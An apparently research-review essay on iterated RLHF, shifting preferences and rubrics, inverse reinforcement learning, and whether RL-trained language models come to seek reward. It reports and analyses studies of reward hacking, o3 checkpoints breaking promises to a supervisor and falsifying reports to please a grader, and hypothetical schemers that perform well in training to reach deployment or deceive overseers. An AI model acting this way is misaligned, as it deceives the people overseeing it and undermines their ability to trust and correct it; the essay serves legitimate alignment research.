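This is equivalent to one round of training on the average of the k reward models, with a penalty of β/k instead of β. Independent errors partly cancel in the average, so their typical size shrinks as 1/√k. An error that every reward model shares, such as a preference for long answers, does not shrink, and the weaker penalty lets the policy exploit it further. If the second reward model were the exact reverse of the first, the two would cancel and the policy would return to π₀.

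Suppose the base policy writes answers A and B equally often, and β is 0.1. The judge scores A higher by 0.2, but the first reward model overrates B by 0.5. All later reward models are correct.

| Round | Score of A minus score of B | Probability of A, fixed reference | Probability of A, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 88% | 95% |

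With the moving reference, one bad round still outweighs a correct one in round 2. By round 4, the policy gives A a higher probability than the penalty was meant to allow.

The moving reference also justifies Gao and colleagues' assumption that distances add up, at least in a simple case. If the scores of the base policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy's distance from the base, measured as √KL, is σ/(√2·β). Dividing β by k therefore multiplies this distance by k, provided that the reward models agree.

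The penalty in RLHF can be measured from a fixed reference policy or from the previous round's policy. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, use a fixed reference in their theory and note that practical algorithms can use the previous round's policy. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme case, in which the previous model is the reference and its log-probability for a response is the reward. If each round reaches its target, the new model's probabilities are the previous model's probabilities squared and rescaled. A model that starts out preferring one of two answers 60% of the time would prefer it 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, with no outside judgement.

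### Retraining on the policy's own output

New comparisons correct a reward model only if it can learn from them. Gauthier and colleagues describe a feedback loop they call alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits a blind spot in the reward model, the reward model retrains on the resulting responses, and its errors grow.

Ordinary RLHF gives the policy no credit for how its responses shape the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues show that a policy that took this effect into account would maximise the current score plus a steering term. In the simplest version, the term they use for a response y is

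−(r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

where r is the reward model's score, U is the true value, and the last factor measures how strongly the score reacts to changes in the reward model's parameters. If the reward model overrates a response, training on the true value will lower its score, so the term is negative and discourages the policy from writing it.

In a small simulation, a policy trained the usual way approached the best action and then drifted away from it, while a policy trained with the steering term reached it. In further tests, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, and larger reward models helped considerably. This fits the gains Wolf and colleagues saw with their larger reward model.

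Gauthier and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds, with a frozen model as the judge. On 817 test questions, they compared two versions of the steering term with ordinary repeated RLHF. The version that used the judge's true preferences won 440 comparisons and lost 256. The version that estimated the term from successive reward models, as a developer would have to, had a small advantage, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

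The derivation assumes that people's preferences are fixed. If responses could change them, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, a policy that received credit for its effect on later scores could also receive credit for changing the preferences those scores are based on.

### When the preferences themselves change

Successive reward models approach one standard, and old comparisons remain useful, as long as the judge's preferences stay the same. If people change their minds, old comparisons become wrong.

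Suppose people always preferred A to B in rounds 1 to 3 but always prefer B in round 4, with equally many comparisons in each round. A wins 75% of the comparisons overall, so a reward model fitted to all four rounds scores A higher by log 3, or about 1.1. Pooling the rounds worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but here it preserves a preference that nobody still holds. Designers can relabel stored experience themselves, whereas relabelling the old pairs would require people to judge them again.

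*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2024) discounts old comparisons instead. Its version of DPO multiplies each comparison's contribution by γ for every time step since people made it. If γ is 0.3 per round in the example, round 4 has 71% of the total weight, and the fitted model scores B higher by about 0.9. The reference policy stays fixed, so old preferences affect the fitted model only through the data, and γ sets how long they last.

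They tested the method on existing datasets and simulated drift by switching, suddenly or gradually, between two reward models that score responses on different qualities. The method clearly outperformed ordinary DPO, which weights old and new comparisons equally, and matched it when preferences did not drift. It requires the time of each comparison, and a developer has to choose γ.

In other cases new preferences add to the old ones without replacing them, as when a company wants a model to be harmless and later also wants it to summarise well. To preserve the earlier preferences, COPR starts each task from the previous policy's weights, uses that policy as the reference, and keeps a small store of old comparisons. At the start of a new task, it measures how far the policy is from the optimum for each earlier task. It then penalises training that increases this distance, and strengthens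 the penalty automatically if the distance grows. *COPR* reports better results than standard continual-learning methods under automated and human evaluation.

A developer therefore needs to know why the judgements changed. Discounting older comparisons suits preferences that people have abandoned, but it would make a model forget a safety rule that still applies if recent comparisons don't cover it.

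### Rubrics revised during training

By 2026, many developers used rubrics as rewards, and a developer can revise a rubric much faster than people can make new comparisons. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 prompts, each with its own rubric. For every prompt, their method compares the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the response satisfies a criterion only by exploiting its wording, a judge model rewrites the criterion or adds one that gives zero reward to responses that use the same trick. Otherwise, the judge turns the main difference in quality into a sharper criterion.

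In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the rubric's only criterion was that the output be a script. The policy wrote Python code. The revised rubric required a broadcast script and did not allow a program.

With fixed rubrics, the policy's win rate against the GPT-4.1 answers peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined. Adding two general rules against exploitation delayed the decline until about step 220. With revised rubrics, the win rate was still rising at step 300 and reached 47%. The training reward dipped around steps 100 and 200, when the policy faced stricter criteria for prompts it had already seen, and then recovered.

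The policy kept its weights throughout, but unlike the continued policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, it did not collapse. The revisions were much smaller, each changing one criterion for one prompt, and they began before the policy had overoptimised much. The run was also short, covering each prompt about three times, so the policy trained on only about two revisions of each rubric.

Human reviewers agreed with 99% of the judge's decisions about exploitation when the judge had the reference answers, but only 67% when it didn't. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also found that outside information helped. Updating the last layer of a reward model during training improved results only slightly when the new labels came from the original reward model's own scores, but much more when information from the policy was added to the scores before each update.

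*RubricArmor* (2026) objects that rubrics revised in this way adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced. A flaw the policy has not yet exploited stays in the rubric, and the judge can remove an exploit only after training has begun to reinforce it.

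## From convergence theorems to claims about motives

Researchers have proved that several RL algorithms converge to a policy that maximises reward. It is tempting to conclude that a model trained with RL wants reward, but the argument needs three premises:

1. The theorem applies to the training run, so the trained policy maximises the training reward.
2. The policy's behaviour shows which reward function it maximises.
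3. A policy that maximises a quantity is pursuing that quantity.

### When a convergence theorem applies

The standard example is Q-learning, which keeps a table with one value estimate for every state–action pair. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) ]

The estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal action values if four conditions hold.

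| Condition | Why the proof needs it | Effect of a changing reward |
|---|---|---|
| One finite MDP with a fixed reward function | Gives the estimates a single target | Breaks the condition if the changes never stop |
| The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often | Gives every estimate unlimited corrections | The agent has to try everything again after each change |
| The step size α shrinks, but not too fast | Averages out noise while letting estimates move any distance | Makes the agent slower to respond to later changes |
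| Each state–action pair has its own entry | Stops one correction from spoiling another estimate | None directly, though large networks break this condition anyway |

More precisely, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) applies this rule separately to the step sizes used on visits to each state–action pair. Every pair must then be visited infinitely often, because a finite number of step sizes, each at most 1, cannot add up to infinity. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof for step sizes of 1/(t + 2)^ν at step t, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

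Such step sizes suit a fixed reward. With ν = 0.8, an estimate that the agent has updated a million times needs about 44,500 more updates to move halfway to a new reward. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate needs seven, but it keeps fluctuating if rewards are noisy.

The theorem still applies after a few changes of reward, because it allows any starting estimates, including poor ones left over from the old reward. It then describes the limit of a run that continues forever after the last change. *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) proves a weaker result that covers Q-learning in environments that never stop changing, provided that the changes stay bounded in the long run. The estimates then end up near the optimal values of a fixed MDP. If no reward changes by more than ε, the optimal values change by at most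 ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε when γ = 0.9.

This helps little when the changes are large. In the three-action example, rewards 1 and 2 each differ from their average by up to 0.5, but Middle is only 0.1 better than the other actions under that average. With errors of that size, we can't tell which action the learner will choose.

Language models do not meet the exploration condition even when the reward is fixed. There are about 10¹²⁰³ possible responses of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so training can try only a tiny fraction of them. Turner's essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, uses the same condition to argue that the theorems do not apply to real agents. If taking a drug gave enough reward, an agent that met the conditions would eventually learn to take it. A real agent that tried every action would soon die, and a sensible one would avoid the drug. The argument removes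 the theorems as a reason to expect reward-seeking, but a policy could still come to seek reward in some other way.

### Which reward a policy reveals

Suppose a policy does maximise some reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover that function from the policy's behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), identify the main difficulty as "degeneracy", meaning that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. The set always includes constant rewards, because every policy is optimal under them.

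Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, works through Ng and Russell's condition. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and the policy takes action a₁ everywhere. Let r list the rewards and let P_a hold the transition probabilities for action a. The policy is optimal if, for every other action a,

(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹ r ≥ 0

in every state. Because the inverse matrix is the successor representation, the condition requires a₁ to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that a leads to. It is linear in r, so if two reward functions satisfy it, every mixture of them does too. A policy that is optimal under each of ten past reward functions is therefore optimal under any weighting of them, and its behaviour cannot show which weighting is right.

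An agent's choice can fit many mixtures of past rewards, even when those rewards favour different actions. In the three-action example, if reward 1 has a weight of w and reward 2 a weight of 1 − w, Left is worth w, Middle 0.6 and Right 1 − w. Right is best for any w below 0.4, so an agent that has switched to Right may be optimal for reward 2 alone or for a mixture in which reward 1 still has a weight of 0.39. If the agent chooses Middle, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 fits, and so does a reward for choosing green actions if Middle is green.

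A policy that chooses at random, with higher probabilities for better actions, gives more information. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study policies that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus of weight λ. They prove that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and for any choice of state values v, the reward function

f(s, a) = λ·log π(a | s) − γ·Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a)·v(s′) + v(s)

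makes π optimal and v its value function. With 100 states and 10 actions there are 1,000 unknown rewards. The policy supplies 900 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so 100 numbers remain free.

With only one state, the policy determines the reward up to a constant, but changing rewards can still mislead the observer. For example, the policy trained on reward 1 and then reward 2 with a moving reference and a penalty of 0.1 chooses Middle 79% of the time and Left and Right 11% each. An observer who knows the penalty but assumes a single round of training would infer that Middle has a reward 0.2 higher than Left and Right, which have equal rewards. The observer has recovered the sum of the two reward functions, which was never itself used in training.

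*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which changes to a reward function leave different kinds of data unchanged. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Suppose Φ is 5 in a hall and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9. A robot then gets an extra 4.5 for entering the hall and loses 5 when it leaves. If it leaves on the next step, discounting reduces the loss to 4.5 and the two cancel. If it stays forever, it loses 0.5 per step, which also adds up to 4.5 after discounting. The difference in total discounted reward between any two routes from the same starting point therefore stays the same, and the robot's behaviour can't show whether its reward includes this bonus for the hall.

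Potential shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment, so it doesn't affect predictions. Changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same is also undetectable, but it can affect predictions about a new environment. Behaviour in a given environment depends only on that average, so rewards for outcomes that never occur there can be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards depend on the state the agent arrives in and an action's outcome probabilities differ in a new environment, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any expected reward in the new one. This problem arises when someone infers a goal from training behaviour and uses it to predict what the model will do elsewhere.

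Varying the environment can reduce the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that if two agents have the same reward function but different discount factors or sufficiently different transitions, their behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. This result may not apply to a model that has learned to pursue one thing in coding and another in conversation, because there may be no single reward function that fits both.

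An observer can also infer the reward from how the policy changes. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, do this from a sequence of policies, assuming that the learner follows the gradient. In the two-arm reversal, a snapshot taken long after the switch still chooses Left almost every time, which suggests that Left has the higher reward. The small rise in the probability of Right from one snapshot to the next shows that training now rewards Right. But the method recovers the reward that drives the updates, not what any snapshot aims at.

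Methods for language models have the same limits. *IR³* (2026) trains a reward model to distinguish an RLHF-trained model's response from a set of responses by the model before RLHF. This reward model estimates how much more likely training made each response. For a model trained over several rounds with a moving reference, the estimate would again be a sum over all the reward models. *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same policy. *Learning from Failures* (2025) reports sharper reconstructions when the method concentrates on examples that the inferred reward gets wrong, but this only reduces the ambiguity.

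### Scoring well and choosing in order to score well

Even if we knew that a policy maximised a particular reward, we would not know why it chose its actions. Suppose that one model reports its mistakes because it is honest, and another does so because it believes that the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards honest reports. Both earn full reward as long as the grader rewards such reports. Turner's essay therefore reserves "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose getting reward over completing the task when it could do only one.

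The two models would come apart if their beliefs about the grader changed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, articles and textbooks, describing a world in which the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
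2. They trained a copy of the checkpoint to predict the text of these documents. This step involved no reward.
3. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

The documents describe two conflicting parties because models tend to assume that everyone agrees. In preliminary tests with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

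In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

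A second honesty test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 kinds of coding task. The tendency to side with the grader grew over four checkpoints, while behavior in conflicts between other parties, such as users and EU law, changed much less. The growth was clear on some tasks and mixed on others.

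To check the method, they trained three models, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party for two of them. The third was meant to please users, but on three of the four tests it leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to the original model's leaning and to weak training. The documents might also favour one party in ways the experiment did not control for.

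Still, the late checkpoints changed their behaviour without receiving any reward from the new grader. A policy that only stores preferences, like the two-arm softmax learner, could not do that. The results are good evidence that these checkpoints used beliefs about the grader to choose actions, at least in the situations tested. They don't show whether the models valued the grader's approval for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

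Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring, is weaker evidence of reward-seeking. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that a model can reward-hack without seeking reward. It might skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about what the grader rewards. The two may often occur together, though. Training one open-weight model to reward-hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a second open-weight model trained to reward-hack, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

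### The dispute over reward as a target

Turner argues that reward in policy-gradient training strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash away. This strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice trash and pick it up. When the robot later learns how the button works, it has no reason to seize it, because training never reinforced thoughts about the button. Selecting for high reward doesn't guarantee a policy that seeks reward either, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive success without making it their aim.

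If this is right, telling a trained model that the reward has changed should have little effect on its behaviour until new updates change its parameters. The gap between 87% and 9% counts against this prediction for the late o3 checkpoint. Turner's original argument fits an agent that begins RL with no concept of reward, but Turner has since accepted that language models are different. Their pretraining data includes text about reward and graders, so RL can reinforce reasoning about them from the start. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward optimisation more likely.

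In December 2025, Turner replied to the suggestion that widespread reward hacking had refuted the essay. Most reported cases involve unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test answers into the code, whereas the essay was about models that pursue the reward signal itself. In an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, a model modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong drive to tamper, but a model could still choose actions for their expected score without tampering with the scoring system.

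Changing the reward could help to separate these possibilities. Suppose developers stop scoring a coding model on unit tests, start scoring it on a reviewer's opinion, and let the model find out about the change. If a frozen copy keeps tailoring its code to the tests, it has probably learned a habit or a proxy. If it tries to impress the reviewer instead, it is tracking whatever determines the score. To rule out a model that wants to please the people it works for, the test should also make the reviewer's preferences conflict with those people's preferences.

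Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates Turner's point as a contrast between selection and incentive. Training a dog with biscuits works partly because the dog likes biscuits, but Ringer compares RL to breeding from the dogs that sit and killing the others, so that no dog ever gets a biscuit. On this account, a model can learn to deceive without wanting reward, because training will reinforce deceptive answers whenever people approve of them. Ringer also allows that training could produce a model with an internal goal closely correlated with reward, and that such a model might deceive people to achieve that goal.

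The breeding analogy leaves out that gradient descent adjusts one network in small steps and can only reach policies along that path. Still, it clearly implies that changing the reward should not affect a policy's behavior until training selects different parameters. This holds for a policy with no information about its reward, but not for one that receives past rewards as input or has read about its grader.

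The objection from meta-learning is that a simple outer algorithm can produce a policy that runs its own reward-maximising algorithm. The usual example is a network that switches arms after a few failures even though its parameters are frozen. Recovery from a reversal with fixed parameters supports the objection, and recovery that needs further training counts against it. The support is stronger if the policy also adapts to kinds of change that were absent from its training, which Wang and colleagues' networks did less well. Even then, the policy might be trying to find the good arm and using reward only as evidence of which arm is good.

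Others expect capable planners to aim at reward. Byrnes argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an AI that plans with a learned model of the world would cooperate only while cooperation served its own interest. The general reasoning is that a planner looks for actions with high predicted reward, and a good enough planner will notice if it can get more by deceiving its overseers or taking control of the reward.

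Such a system, though, maximises its prediction of reward, which can be out of date. DreamerV2, which plans in this way, kept overestimating a target's reward after researchers had reduced that reward. A planner with that error heads for the old target even if it is otherwise extremely capable. Byrnes's view would be supported if a planner learned of a change in the reward and immediately revised its plans to suit, including by adopting plans its designers would reject. Continuing to act on the old reward would count against the view only if the planner's predictions already reflected the change. Turner adds that an agent with a goal such as tidying would have a reason to leave the reward button alone, because pressing it could train the goal away.

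### Slow adaptation and old goals

The reverse mistake is to conclude that a policy is attached to its old goal because it adapts slowly. In the two-arm reversal, a learner consisting of two numbers kept choosing Left long after Left stopped being rewarded, because its gradients were small. Replay buffers full of old labels, a lack of exploration and lost plasticity all produce similar delays.

Slow switching can be the best way to maximise reward. In the swapping-arms problem, the optimal agent keeps pulling the old arm until it has enough evidence of a swap. The lower bounds on dynamic regret also apply to every algorithm, whatever its policies aim at.

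A better test of attachment gives the policy clear information about the new reward, an action that earns it, and an obstacle to the old behaviour. Suppose a robot learned to leave a maze by the north exit, and the designers now reward the south exit. If we freeze the policy and block its usual corridor, a policy that has memorised a sequence of turns will walk into the barrier. A policy that finds another way north, even though its input shows that only the south exit is rewarded, behaves much more like an agent with a goal. This persistence is evidence only about the situations tested, and we would need to check that the robot can use the information about the south exit.

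The early o3 checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time under the two sets of documents, so its behaviour depended much less on the grader than the late checkpoint's did. This may not reflect a firmer commitment to honesty, because both rates were well below its rate before it read any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent. An early checkpoint may also be worse at recalling what it has read, although they examined several such explanations for the trend in coding style and found none that accounted for it.

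## Whether "the reward" can be what a model aims at

The late o3 checkpoints changed their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader changed. One explanation is that they aim at reward, but after many revisions "reward" could mean the first reward function, the latest, the average, or the one active in the current episode. These are identical when the reward function is fixed, so nothing in training distinguishes aiming at one from aiming at another, but they differ once the function is revised.

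### Five possible targets

Suppose a model has been trained on reward 1 and then on reward 2 in the three-action example. The developers now adopt reward 3, which gives 1 for a new action, Up, and 0 for everything else. There is a button that writes a score of 2 into the training record, regardless of what the reward function would give. The model knows all this, and we freeze its parameters.

| What the model aims at | Information it needs | Choice after the change | When training would favour this aim |
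|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | What reward 1 pays for | Left | Before the first revision |
| Reward 2 | What reward 2 pays for | Right | While reward 2 applies |
| Average of all rewards so far | Each reward and how long it applied | Middle | When nothing shows which reward is active |
| Function active in this episode | Which function scores this episode | Up | When the model can tell which one is active |
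| Score that the training process records | How the process produces the score, including its faults | Button | When the model can tell, and more so if it can exploit a fault |

If the three rewards have equal weight, the average reward is 0.4 for Middle and 1/3 for each of Left, Right and Up, so the third model keeps choosing Middle.

A model can aim at what scores well under reward 1 without having a concept of reward. It prefers Left, and "aiming at the reward" describes the origin of that preference, not its content. Only a model that aims at the active function or at the recorded score needs beliefs about how its work will be scored.

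"The latest reward" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean either reward 2, which is the last function the model trained on, or whichever function the developers adopted most recently. A model that aimed at the most recently adopted function would choose Up once it was told about the revision. It would act like a model that aims at the active function, except when an older function scores the episode, for example because one team has not yet switched.

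The active function and the recorded score agree in every episode where the scoring works, so training on those episodes cannot favour one over the other. The button is needed to tell them apart.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shows that even "the score" has several versions. A model might seek reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. If a model is scored on a task and then scored separately for admitting any cheating, the admission is its own episode, even within one conversation. A model that cares only about the current episode would then cheat on the task and afterwards confess.

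Another model might care only about the return on its current action. With a single reward at the end of the episode and no discounting, every action in the episode has the same return, so this model behaves like one that seeks reward on the episode. A third model might seek influence, meaning it wants its own way of choosing actions to survive training and keep shaping behaviour after release.

High return and influence can conflict even in ordinary training. PPO limits how far one update can move an action's probability, usually to around 20%. Suppose a return of 5 is enough to reach that limit. A gamble with a 10% chance of a return of 100 has an expected return of 10, so a return-seeker prefers it to a guaranteed 5. But training strengthens the guaranteed option every time and the gamble only one time in ten.

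### Why revisions might favour the score

Choosing Left scored well under reward 1 but not under reward 2. A model that works out what the grader rewards and then does it keeps scoring well after the change, as long as it can still work that out. The reasoning that reward 1 strengthened still helps under reward 2, whereas training has to undo a preference for Left. Højmark and colleagues expect more RL to have a similar effect even if the reward function doesn't change, because tracking what the grader rewards scores well in many environments.

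Biologists have a formula for this kind of selection, the Price equation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to traits of a model's responses. If T is the average level of a trait and each response's trait score s never changes, then

T_{t+1} − T_t = Cov(ω_t, s)

where ω_t is the factor by which update t multiplies a response's probability. Suppose 1% of responses involve reasoning about the grader, and an update makes each of them 10% more likely. The covariance is 0.001, and the share rises to 1.1%. The trait need not be what earned the reward. In the paper's simulations, the rewards stay the same while the researchers change which responses carry the trait. The reward follows the same course every time, but the trait does not.

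Revisions could create this covariance. Suppose, for example, that 1% of responses reason about the current grader and score 0.9 in every round. The rest follow habits, which also score 0.9 once training has adjusted them. A revision cuts the habits' score to 0.5, and the gap of 0.4 then shrinks by 1% per step as the habits adapt. Summed over all steps, the gap is 40.

With the exponential update that sums past values and a learning rate of 0.05, each revision multiplies the odds of grader reasoning by e² ≈ 7.4. Its share rises from 1% to 7% after one revision, 36% after two and 80% after three. Once the habits have recovered, the share stays constant until the next revision.

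The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Revisions needed for a share of 50% |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Habits adapt ten times as fast | 23 |
| Habits adapt ten times as fast, and grader reasoning starts at 1 in 10,000 | 47 |
| Habits adapt ten times as fast, with ten kinds of task | 5 |
| Ordinary policy gradient instead of the exponential update | About 54 |

The row with ten kinds of task assumes that each kind gets as much training as before. It also assumes that strengthening the reasoning in one kind strengthens it half as much in the other nine, while habits do not carry over at all. Training on varied tasks can therefore partly replace repeated revisions. Ordinary policy gradient is slow because it scales each change by how often the model already reasons this way.

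A model with no concept of a grader could still learn a good habit for every task, so reasoning about the grader may never appear. Whether a real run resembles any row of the table depends on how much better the reasoning scores, how fast habits adapt, and how far each generalizes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common, and tests it on several RL pipelines.

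Once reasoning about the grader is common, revising the grader further may do little to remove it, because a model that correctly predicts each new grader still scores well. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by the same researchers, states that developers cannot reward a model for not trying to achieve high reward.

The follow-up discusses inoculation prompting as one way to weaken the pressure. Developers tell the model during training that they want the rewarded behaviour, even where it looks like cheating, so that the model is never reinforced for disregarding their wishes. The follow-up predicts that this would slow the growth of reward-seeking without stopping it, and might speed it up in situations where the model had not noticed a conflict.

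### Three objections

A network first learns habits, such as "write the code this way", from its early rewards, and it can take very long to unlearn them. In the calculation above, slow unlearning helps reasoning about the grader spread, because the gap lasts longer. But that assumes the model sometimes reasons about the grader. If it almost never does, this reasoning is rarely rewarded, and the habits may adapt before it can spread.

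Revisions may also be too few or too small. Wolf and colleagues' experiment with repeated RLHF had only four rounds. Many revisions change only one criterion. If a revision lowers the habits' score by 0.02 instead of 0.4, it multiplies the odds by about 1.1 instead of 7.4, and reaching even odds would take about 46 revisions. Developers who alternate between a few reward functions may get a model with one habit for each.

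The most serious objection is that, in iterated RLHF, nothing in the prompt shows that the reward model has changed. A model that reasons about the grader has to guess what the grader rewards, using only what it has read about graders or learned from earlier updates. If it always guesses that graders reward long answers, it behaves exactly like a model that writes long answers out of habit, and it loses just as much reward when the next reward model scores short ones higher.

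Training might then correct the guess without changing the aim, which would look like a change of values from outside. Højmark and colleagues raise the same worry about safety training, which could teach a model what graders reward in a particular setting without changing what the model aims at. As preliminary support, they cite a 2025 experiment in which such training generalized less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

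A model that aims at the score may also guess wrong about how it is graded and score badly. OpenAI notes that "metagaming", its term for reasoning about oversight that goes beyond the scenario in front of the model, can be wrong about how the oversight works.

### The behavioural selection model

The argument so far compares habits with one rival, whereas Redwood Research's behavioural selection model compares every kind of motivation in the same way. It treats an AI model's behaviour as the product of many internal patterns, each pushing towards certain actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. To predict which motivations survive, we work out which actions each would cause during training, then use a causal graph to trace how those actions affect its influence on the released model.

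Consider a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a rating from a reward model. If some tests are faulty, a motivation to write correct code gets less than the maximum, because correct code fails those tests. Redwood Research describes three kinds of motivation that can get close to the maximum:

- Fitness-seekers aim at influence in the released model, or at something that directly causes it, such as reward.
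- Schemers aim at something that influence would bring about. A model that wants a certain long-term future may need to reach deployment to promote it, so it performs well in training.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives, such as passing the tests whatever they check and flattering the reward model, which add up to high reward.

Revising the reward mainly selects against kludges, since a drive to flatter one reward model may not earn reward from the next. But a schemer can adapt to a new grader as easily as a reward-seeker can, because its reason for pleasing graders has not changed. The selection argument therefore supports any aim that survives revision, not just the score.

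Redwood Research gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer has the extra thought "do this only while it serves my long-term goal". That thought never changes its behaviour in training, so it may gradually disappear.

Developers also select among models by testing them before release and changing the training when they see bad behaviour. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers actually give a model control of its reward in an isolated system and observe what it does. A model that wants reward on the episode should take the maximum even if it knows this will stop its release, while a model that wants influence should decline. If developers train against whatever the tests catch, they may remove the reward-seekers and keep the influence-seekers, or they may instead teach reward-seekers not to believe the tests are honest.

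How likely a motivation is depends partly on how well it does in training. All other influences are called "implicit priors", such as how simple the motivation is or how close it is to what the model learned from text. These may matter more than selection. If a model never tries a reward hack during training, the hack cannot be reinforced, however much reward it would have earned. Developers also shape motives directly with text, which has no obvious place in the causal graph. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* quotes a finding that models learn their constitution, the description of the character their developer wants, better from documents than from chat examples.

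The model also covers little of what happens when an AI thinks about its own goals. Redwood Research expects fitness-seeking to be unstable under reflection. An AI with short-term aims has little reason to preserve them, so a small long-term goal it also has may come to dominate. The concept of reward also applies poorly outside training. It is unclear what maximising reward would mean for a system that controlled its whole scoring process.

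The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever a released model is given a task that nobody grades. A reward-seeker might behave as if it were still in training, no matter how strong the evidence that it is not. Or it might give reward less weight as it becomes surer that no grader is present, and act more on its other motives. Two models that both aim at "the reward" could therefore behave differently after release.

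### What language models do

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluation script or a monitor after release. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input, since a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat.

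They measure it with the pairs of copies trained on opposite documents. For some feature f of the output, such as breaking a promise, the grader gap is

gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

On the promise-breaking test, the gap was 16 percentage points early in o3's training and 78 late in it.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable because capable models suspect a test. When the researchers wrote a prompt in which the grader and the users preferred different code styles, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code in the users' style. The o3 checkpoints were less careful. When asked for a random odd number in a prompt with a stray block of text indicating that a grader rewarded even ones, a late checkpoint answered 4.

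On such tests, 30–32% of transcripts from two o3 checkpoints contained written reasoning about graders, while 39–42% ended in an action aimed at the grader. So at least 7% ended in such an action with no written reasoning about graders. This is a reason to measure behaviour instead of reading the reasoning.

A large grader gap does not show which of the five targets the model had. A model that aimed at the function it had last trained on, but was unsure what that function rewarded, could also change its behaviour after reading about the grader's preferences. The documents described those preferences without indicating when the grader adopted them.

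The gap also doesn't show why the model pleases the grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models probably do so without a further motive. It proposes testing this by changing a model's beliefs about whether graders can affect its long-term goals. A model that pleases graders only to protect such a goal should stop when it believes they can't affect it.

Other models show signs of similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and tailored their answers to it. They also report that a monitor reading the model's internal activity detected awareness of graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though awareness alone does not show that the model acted on it.

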